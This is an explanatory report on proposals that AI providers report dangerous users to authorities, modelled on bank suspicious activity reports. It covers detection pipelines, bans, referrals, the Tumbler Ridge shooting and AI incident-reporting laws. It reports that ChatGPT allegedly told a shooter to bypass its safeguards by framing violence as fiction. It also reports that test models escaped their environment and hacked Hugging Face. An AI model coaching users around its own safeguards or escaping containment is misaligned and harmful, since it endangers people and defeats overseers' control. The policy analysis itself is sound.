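# Proposals that AI model providers report misuse to authorities, modeled on bank suspicious activity reports

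## How banks report suspicious customers to the government

Several researchers and legislators propose requiring companies that run AI models to detect users who are trying to do serious harm and report them to a public authority. They base this on the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a US bank must file with the Treasury when it suspects that a transaction involves crime.

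People debating these proposals often confuse two kinds of report. In a misuse report, the provider (the company that runs the model and gives others access to it) tells an authority about a user, such as someone who asked a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. An incident report is about the model or its developer, and covers cases where the model failed, showed a dangerous capability, or was copied by thieves. The SAR is a template for misuse reports, because a bank normally files it about a customer and not about its own mistakes. US law already requires online services to make a similar kind of report when they find child sexual abuse material.

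Banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has amended several times, notably in 2001 and 2020. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the act. Casinos, stockbrokers, insurers and money transmitters also file SARs, but banks are the usual example.

### One report, from alert to search

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days in one week. Whenever a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must file a routine form called a currency transaction report. Splitting up a sum to stay under that limit is a crime called structuring, so her deposits may set off an alert. Software usually raises the alert at larger banks, while at small ones an employee notices something odd or goes through the day's transaction lists. The bank can also compare the deposits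 with what it learned when she opened the account, because know-your-customer (KYC) rules required it to verify her identity and work out what sort of business she would do.

An analyst then closes the alert or, much less often, opens an investigation. The best detailed account is *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of eleven banks and credit unions by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. Big banks file on a larger share of alerts. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, their trade group, 19 large banks reported about 16 million alerts and 640,000 SARs for 2017, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. The time spent per case varies widely. One bank in GAO's sample spent under two hours on each structuring case, while another spent about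 80 hours on each of two possible frauds involving older customers.

The legal test is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the Treasury regulation. A bank must file if a transaction, completed or only attempted, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does;
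- the customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

"Reason to suspect" is the demanding part of the test, because a bank that overlooked obvious signs cannot defend itself by saying it suspected nothing. But the test still requires far less than proof. The café owner's four deposits total $38,000, which is large enough to report. The analyst has to judge whether the owner is splitting a larger sum or simply takes in about $9,500 a day.

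Money services businesses, such as check cashers, must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, under a parallel rule in eCFR. The federal bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, also lists crimes that banks must report: crimes by insiders involving any amount, other crimes involving $5,000 or more if the bank can identify a suspect, and those involving $25,000 or more if it cannot.

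A bank must file a SAR within 30 days of detecting facts that may call for one. If it has not yet identified a suspect, it has up to 60 days. In urgent cases, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The main part of the form is a written narrative. According to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024), regulators fault banks for narratives that do not document who did what, when, where and why, or that leave out connected people. The bank keeps the supporting documents for five years and must give them to FinCEN or law enforcement on request.

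The report then goes into FinCEN's database. FinCEN does some analysis itself, but other agencies do most of the searching. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 federal, state and local agencies can use its search tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches that year. Federal agencies with the data built into their own systems ran another 61 million. An investigator who searches for the café owner's name, perhaps while investigating somebody else, finds the SAR and learns which bank to approach. The SAR itself rarely appears in court. Investigators use it to locate accounts and then build the case on the bank's records.

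### Secrecy, immunity and sharing between banks

The café owner's bank may not tell her about any of this. Neither the bank nor its staff may disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. If someone subpoenas a SAR in a lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. Officials who hold SARs are under a similar ban. These rules exist because disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file, according to the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) from FinCEN and four bank regulators.

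The ban covers the report but not the facts behind it. The bank may ask the café owner where the cash came from, or tell her that it is closing her account over suspected fraud. She may well guess that the bank has filed a report, and the regulators accept that.

A customer cannot answer a report she has never seen. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil argue in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) that this problem gets worse as banks replace fixed rules with machine learning. A fixed rule at least ties suspicion to a particular act, whereas a statistical model may flag a pattern across many data points that even the bank's staff cannot explain. Their argument is legal, and they do not count how many people are wrongly flagged. Such a count is very hard to get because the reports are secret. The customer also has little legal basis for an objection, since US courts have long treated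 account records as the bank's own.

A legal rule called a safe harbor protects the bank and its employees from liability in lawsuits over making a report or not telling the customer about it. It also covers voluntary reports of possible crimes that don't meet the test for mandatory reporting.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also lets registered institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. Sharing can expose someone who spreads cash over three banks and looks harmless at each. The institutions can discuss a customer and the customer's transactions, but they still may not reveal that a SAR exists. More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, FinCEN reports, and about 65,500 SARs that year mentioned such sharing. That is 1.4% of the total, so most reports still reflect what a single institution could see.

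Under section 314(a), investigators can also ask FinCEN to have thousands of institutions check their records for named suspects. They made 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025.

### What the reports are worth and what they cost

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal 2024, an average of 12,870 a day according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They filed 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, roughly double the 2019 total of about 2.3 million. The ten largest filers submitted about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

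Banks and the government give very different pictures of how much suspicious activity reports (SARs) are used. Critics often cite a Bank Policy Institute survey, which found that among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute represents the companies that pay for the reporting, but the bigger problem is that the figure counts only cases in which an investigator came back to the bank. It misses investigators who read a SAR in FinCEN's database and go no further, or who use it to rule someone out. The 4% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often SARs are used.

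Government figures are much higher and have the opposite weakness. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations from 2015 through 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include routine cash reports as well as SARs. A FinCEN review found that 88.6% of the cases the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one such report on the main subject, but this doesn't show that the reports contributed to the cases. The review's more informative finding is that 11.7% of those investigators' new cases started from a Bank Secrecy Act report, nearly always a SAR. FinCEN also found that about 90% of the database users who answered its survey considered the data valuable, though it warns that low response rates may limit the conclusions that can be drawn.

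SARs start perhaps one in ten cases at an agency that specializes in financial crime, and investigators consult them in many other cases. The share of the 4.8 million SARs that are ever useful to anyone is unknown.

The costs are better documented. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on Bank Secrecy Act compliance of all kinds. For SARs alone, GAO estimated that each report cost between about $300 and $18,000, depending on the bank. Around 83% of that went on monitoring transactions and investigating alerts, and only about 7% on completing and filing the form. This may partly explain a long-running dispute over how many hours each SAR takes. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while large banks told the institute 21.41.

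### Defensive filing and missing feedback

Part of the volume is probably defensive filing, in which banks report doubtful cases mainly to avoid a penalty for missing one. TD Bank paid roughly $3 billion in penalties in October 2024, in part for willfully failing to file SARs on $1.5 billion of transactions. By contrast, an unnecessary SAR takes some staff time, and the safe harbor protects the bank from liability to the customer. The number of defensive SARs is hard to establish because no bank would label one that way.

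In October 2000, FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks file again at least every 90 days while suspicious activity continued. Over the years, cautious banks came to treat this as an obligation to re-review every customer they had reported. FinCEN did not correct this impression until 2025.

Banks get very little feedback on their reports, though more would help them tell useful reports from useless ones. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) attributes this to the agencies that use the reports. Most do not record which SARs they used or what came of them, so FinCEN has no comprehensive data to pass on. Congress ordered the Justice Department to produce annual statistics on the use of SARs, but the department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new figures the law required. Officials told GAO that one investigation may involve reading more than a hundred reports, that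 nobody had defined what counts as "use", and that SARs cannot be counted from court filings because secrecy keeps them out. FinCEN does write to institutions whose reports contributed to cases nominated for its annual awards. There were 37 such cases in fiscal 2025.

Defenders of the system reply that an inquiry rate is the wrong measure, because a report nobody needs today can identify a suspect years later. This is plausible, since officials told GAO that investigators mostly use the reports early on, to develop leads, and that cases can last for years. Testing the claim would require data on the time between the filing of a report and its use. Congress asked for that data as well, but even the two agencies with the best records, the tax investigators and the Secret Service, do not track it.

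### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have begun to discourage low-value filings. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators published answers to common questions about SARs. They said that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, so the café owner's bank needs some further reason to think she is evading the rule. Banks also need not run a separate review of a customer after filing, or document a decision *not* to file. The 4.8 million figure predates these answers, which came out just after fiscal 2025 ended.

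In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, which would let banks shift effort from lower-risk to higher-risk activity. If a bank had set up its compliance program properly, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, FinCEN also conceded that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. FinCEN's April proposal was still not final as of August, according to the accounting firm BDO, and banks would have about a year to comply once it was. In November FinCEN proposed changes to the information banks collect about the owners of business accounts (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026).

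Firms still face large fines. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) records a $125 million fine against the broker UBS Financial Services in August 2026 for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. Because fines can be that large, a cautious compliance officer still has a reason to file a report when in doubt.

### What a copy for AI would have to supply

Anyone who wants to build the same system for AI providers has seven things to settle:

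1. Who files: only the companies that develop large models, or also those that resell access to them.
2. What triggers a report. A bank starts from a transaction with a dollar amount, and a conversation has neither.
3. What the report contains, in particular whether it includes the user's conversations or only a description of them.
4. Who receives it, and whether that body can keep a database that investigators will actually search.
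5. By when. Thirty days may do for money laundering but not for a planned attack.
6. What legal protection the provider gets if it reports someone who turns out to be harmless.
7. How secret the report is, and whether anyone other than the provider and the authorities can ever check it.

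## How AI providers find misuse and whom they tell now

Large AI providers already look for dangerous users, ban them and occasionally tell someone else. US federal law requires providers to report users in cases of child sexual exploitation. In most other cases, the provider decides whether to tell anyone.

### From flag to ban

The fullest public description of the process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026). Automated systems check conversations first, using classifiers (models trained to score text for signs of, say, a threat), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. A single message can look harmless when the wider pattern does not, so OpenAI has also been training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over one long conversation or several.

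Trained staff then read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case up for closer review. Most flags for planned violence are probably false alarms because so few users plan any. For illustration, suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who intends an attack, and a good classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. In ten million conversations, the classifier would find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine.

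When reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans any others it can connect to the same person and tries to prevent that person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also, since July 2026, alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures on the accounts it bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals don't measure the number of dangerous people, because they cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer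 Claude. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. A year earlier it had reversed about 1,000 bans on 35,000 appeals, or 3%. The higher reversal rate could mean that bans became less accurate or that reviews became more generous, and the figures don't separate the two.

All of this depends on the provider running the model. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its files and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see what they do with it.

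Most cases end when the provider bans the user or dismisses the flag. In a small share of cases, the provider also tells someone outside the company, and whom it tells depends mostly on the kind of misuse.

### Public reports on malicious users

Providers tell the public about some of the hackers, scammers and propagandists they ban. OpenAI has published threat-intelligence reports since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since then. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries who had used its Gemini model. Anthropic began publishing similar reports in April 2025.

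Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities.

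OpenAI's report of February 2026 describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI concluded from those requests that Chinese law enforcement was running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. A provider can therefore learn about an operation even when its model contributed little to it, much as a bank may learn about a fraud from one odd transfer. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that OpenAI also banned romance scammers and people posing as law firms and US officials.

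These reports are useful to security teams, but they are a poor measure of misuse. The companies do not use common definitions. OpenAI counts networks, while Google has counted the countries hackers came from. A "network" may be a handful of accounts or a few hundred, so the totals cannot be added up or compared. The reports also lack denominators. OpenAI, for example, says it disrupted 40 networks, but not how many it investigated or how much activity it searched to find them. If the next report has twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

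No one outside the provider routinely checks the reports. The provider chooses which cases to publish and holds nearly all the evidence. After the November 2025 disclosure, several security researchers complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces that would let other companies confirm the account or look for the same intruders. Providers have fair reasons to withhold some details, since banned users can read the reports too. A confidential report to an authority would avoid that problem.

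### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. NCMEC is a nonprofit that Congress has authorized to run a clearinghouse, the CyberTipline. Its staff review each report and forward it to the right police force. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. A separate section limits providers' liability for reporting.

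The statute expressly states that providers need not search for the material, an exemption the Bank Secrecy Act does not give banks. An online service that never scans its users' uploads breaks no rule and will have little to report. The big AI companies choose to scan anyway.

OpenAI sent 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) records an 80-fold increase between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 613 a year earlier. These figures count reports rather than offenders. OpenAI says it may file several reports on one user or one image, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. The growth may also come from more users, more uploads or better scanning.

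Hash matching, which recognizes files already identified as illegal, produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, or 84%. A classifier for previously unknown material produced another 2,018, and 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. If the reporting duty were extended to other misuse, hash matching would not detect a planned shooting, because there is no known file to match. Possessing an illegal image is itself the crime, but a violent conversation may be a plan, a story or a bad joke, and a reviewer has to decide which.

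### When a provider may go to the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from giving the contents to the government without a warrant or other legal process. Under an emergency exception, a provider may disclose communications if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The act does not require the provider to do so, even if it is convinced a user will kill someone. Congress wrote the law with email and remote data storage in mind, and it is debatable whether it covers conversations with a chatbot.

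When a government asks for user data, Anthropic requires valid legal process, except in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, also lets it share data on its own initiative when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. This standard is broader than the emergency exception because it covers property damage and does not require that the harm be imminent.

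OpenAI's transparency figures count requests from governments, not referrals, which are the reports a provider chooses to send to police. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one of them. It received 28 in the first half of 2026.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to alert Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to police, because it did not judge that the conversations showed a credible and imminent threat.

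On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police released her name. OpenAI then gave that account to the police.

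This case shows a drawback of banning users without reporting them. The ban alerted the user that OpenAI had noticed her and closed the one account that reviewers knew to watch, while the police learned nothing. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. But officers had already been to the home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized firearms there and later returned them. OpenAI had only the chats, but a referral in June 2025 would have let police consider them alongside that history.

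OpenAI's first formal response was a letter to Canada's AI minister in late February. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, promised better detection of banned users who return, stronger protocols for contacting police and a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI has since said it would refer such an account if it found one today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April. A Canadian bill also followed the case.

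Under the revised criteria in its April 28 post, OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is close to the old standard, which Gizmodo described in 2025 as allowing reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. However, OpenAI has changed how it judges imminence. A user no longer has to name a target, a means and a time before reviewers can treat the risk as imminent and credible, and OpenAI consults mental-health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. The change loosens the standard, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI has not published the "structured criteria" its investigators use to grade risk.

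In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that, according to the magazine, the chatbot advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes one reply: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, so these details are less certain than the ones OpenAI has confirmed.

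Until then, most of the argument had been about whether OpenAI should have reported the user. If the new account is right, the model had failed too, and the same conversations would have justified both a misuse report about her and an incident report about ChatGPT. The fictional framing would also have made the reviewers' work harder, since many harmless people write violent fiction with chatbots. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, responded by asking the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI.

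### Referrals since then

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to its October 30 post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. That is about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. US financial institutions file nearly 13,000 SARs a day. The comparison is rough because thousands of institutions file SARs, and because a SAR usually goes into a database, while a referral may lead officers to visit someone's home.

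Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its practice changed after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or give the number of arrests. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories in support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

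The other story is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators say that for about two months he talked with ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. The case is also weak support for the third-quarter figure. Counting back from the release date puts the arrest around June 20, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter began.

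OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not committed to including a breakdown of referrals.

Anthropic has published no total, but three of its referrals became public between August and December 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the first, in San Francisco. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published who makes such decisions, how fast, or by what threshold. The timing supports his complaint, because more than three days is a long wait if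 the company thought an attack was imminent, and otherwise it was applying a looser test that users cannot look up.

In late September, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin, citing the arrest record, reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company told law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and on September 30 prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. She later said she used AI like a diary. The Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that another person may view, so her defense could well argue that it doesn't cover a message to a chatbot.

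The third case began in November, when a man in South Korea threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. They searched his home on December 2, with a tactical unit present in case of emergency, according to local reports cited in New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). They found nothing dangerous and closed the case. He had apparently made the threat as a joke after getting frustrated with Claude's answers.

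Three cases are too few to judge Anthropic's accuracy, and cases that reach the press are unlikely to be typical. Two of the three were threats against Anthropic, which decided for itself whether a threat to its own staff was serious enough to report. A bank that loses money to fraud can also be the victim of what it reports, but it has a legal test to apply, and an examiner may later ask how it applied that test.

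## What incident-reporting proposals and laws require

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to file incident reports. Some incidents involve a malicious user, so these laws occasionally require developers to report misuse.

### An early blueprint

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a reporting system for "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. The coauthors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind. They sort what a developer knows into three categories and give each its own audience:

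- **Development and deployment** covers how the developer trains its models, what training it plans next and where customers use the results. Only government would receive this.
- **Risks and harms** covers safety-test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses in which the harm did not happen. Government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society would all receive it.
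- **Mitigations** covers safeguards, security and the screening of staff and customers. It would go to the same three groups.

A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. The independent experts would also advise government on what to ask for.

Developers worry that reports will leak trade secrets or embarrass them. To protect trade secrets, an incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design, training methods and data. Developers could also share the most dangerous findings only with particular agencies. To protect reputations, government would get the developer's name, but rivals and outside experts could get versions without it. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may still guess the name from the tests described.

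The proposal is mainly about models, but some of its provisions concern users. Incident records would include the "actors involved". An appendix on biological risks lists usage policy violations as reportable and suggests that developers collect know-your-customer information on people who want access to certain risky capabilities. The proposal does not specify when a developer should report a particular user to the police.

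Developers could adopt the system voluntarily, but a company that admits its failures while competitors stay silent may lose business. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that all developers commit in advance and pay a deposit, which they get back in stages for taking part in good faith. The alternative is regulation, with a safe harbor for developers that report, money for the agencies that read the reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. But a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously.

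Several of these ideas are now law. Large developers in California and Illinois must publish summaries of their risk assessments, and frontier developers must report certain incidents to the state. Illinois also requires annual outside audits from 2028 and charges large developers for the cost of running the system. But neither state requires reports of near misses, gives developers a safe harbor for reporting, or arranges for them to exchange incident reports.

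### What the laws cover

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, which closely follows SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two acts take effect on January 1, 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026).

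In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to comply, including the deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

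| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | One of four "critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
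| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | The same four incidents | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with at least 10^25 operations | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

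The four incidents in the California and Illinois statutes are narrow:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

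A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed.

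California's statute counts the reporting deadline from the day the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's counts it from when the developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The Illinois test is closer to the "reason to suspect" test for banks, since a developer with strong evidence cannot wait until it is certain.

Both states require every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but their laws allow fines for failing to report only if the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million.

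The public will see little of what developers report. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, although officials may pass them to other agencies, lawmakers or the federal government. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that leaves out company names, and Illinois must do the same from January 2029.

The EU system requires more follow-up than California's. Signatories of the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must explain the root cause and the chain of events. The California form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

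### OpenAI's request to California

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the event did not trigger the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company normally does not.

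In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents, which the company defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face hack, but apparently not a model in testing that tried to copy its own weights without touching another company's systems.

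California responded with measures that do not give developers the new reporting duty OpenAI asked for. On September 9 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws that OpenAI supported. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating organizations to verify AI systems and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. Later that month, amid alarm over incidents like the July hack, Newsom told state agencies to draw up new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). The order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. A governor's order cannot change the list of incidents in SB 53, and auditors check whether a company follows the existing rules.

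### The federal bill

The federal proposal closest to the bank system is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in the U.S. House in June. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and developers pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report any incident listed in the bill within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that it had occurred, and sooner if it posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

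The list is much longer than California's, and most of it does not depend on anyone getting hurt. It includes:

- a model trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorized access to systems;
- theft of model weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success;
- capabilities that could seriously help people attack important computer systems or build weapons;
- a model showing, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious consequences for security or safety.

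Near misses count under the bill if the harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. For example, a model might give someone workable instructions for a weapon that the person lacks the skill to build. An event is not a near miss if the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm.

Each report under the bill must include any known or suspected "threat actor", so a developer could have to identify a user. Commerce could then pass the report to law enforcement or intelligence agencies. These reports resemble SARs in this respect, although something about the model still triggers the developer's duty to report.

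The legal protections also differ. The banks' safe harbor protects them from lawsuits by customers, while Moran's bill mainly limits how a developer's reports can be used against it. Courts could not admit the reports as evidence against the developer, and regulators could not use them to take action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This makes sense for a company that is partly reporting its own failures, but a wrongly accused user who sued the developer could not use the report as evidence. A bank may not tell a customer about a report, but nothing in the bill forbids a developer from telling a user.

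Commerce could inspect a developer's records and fine it up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer that filed a report 30 days late could in theory owe $60 million. Penalties of that size may encourage defensive filing, particularly since the bill bars most uses of a report against the developer. But the "reasonably believes" standard demands less of developers than "has reason to suspect" would. Because the bill does not require developers to monitor users, one that never looked for warning signs could argue that it had no such belief.

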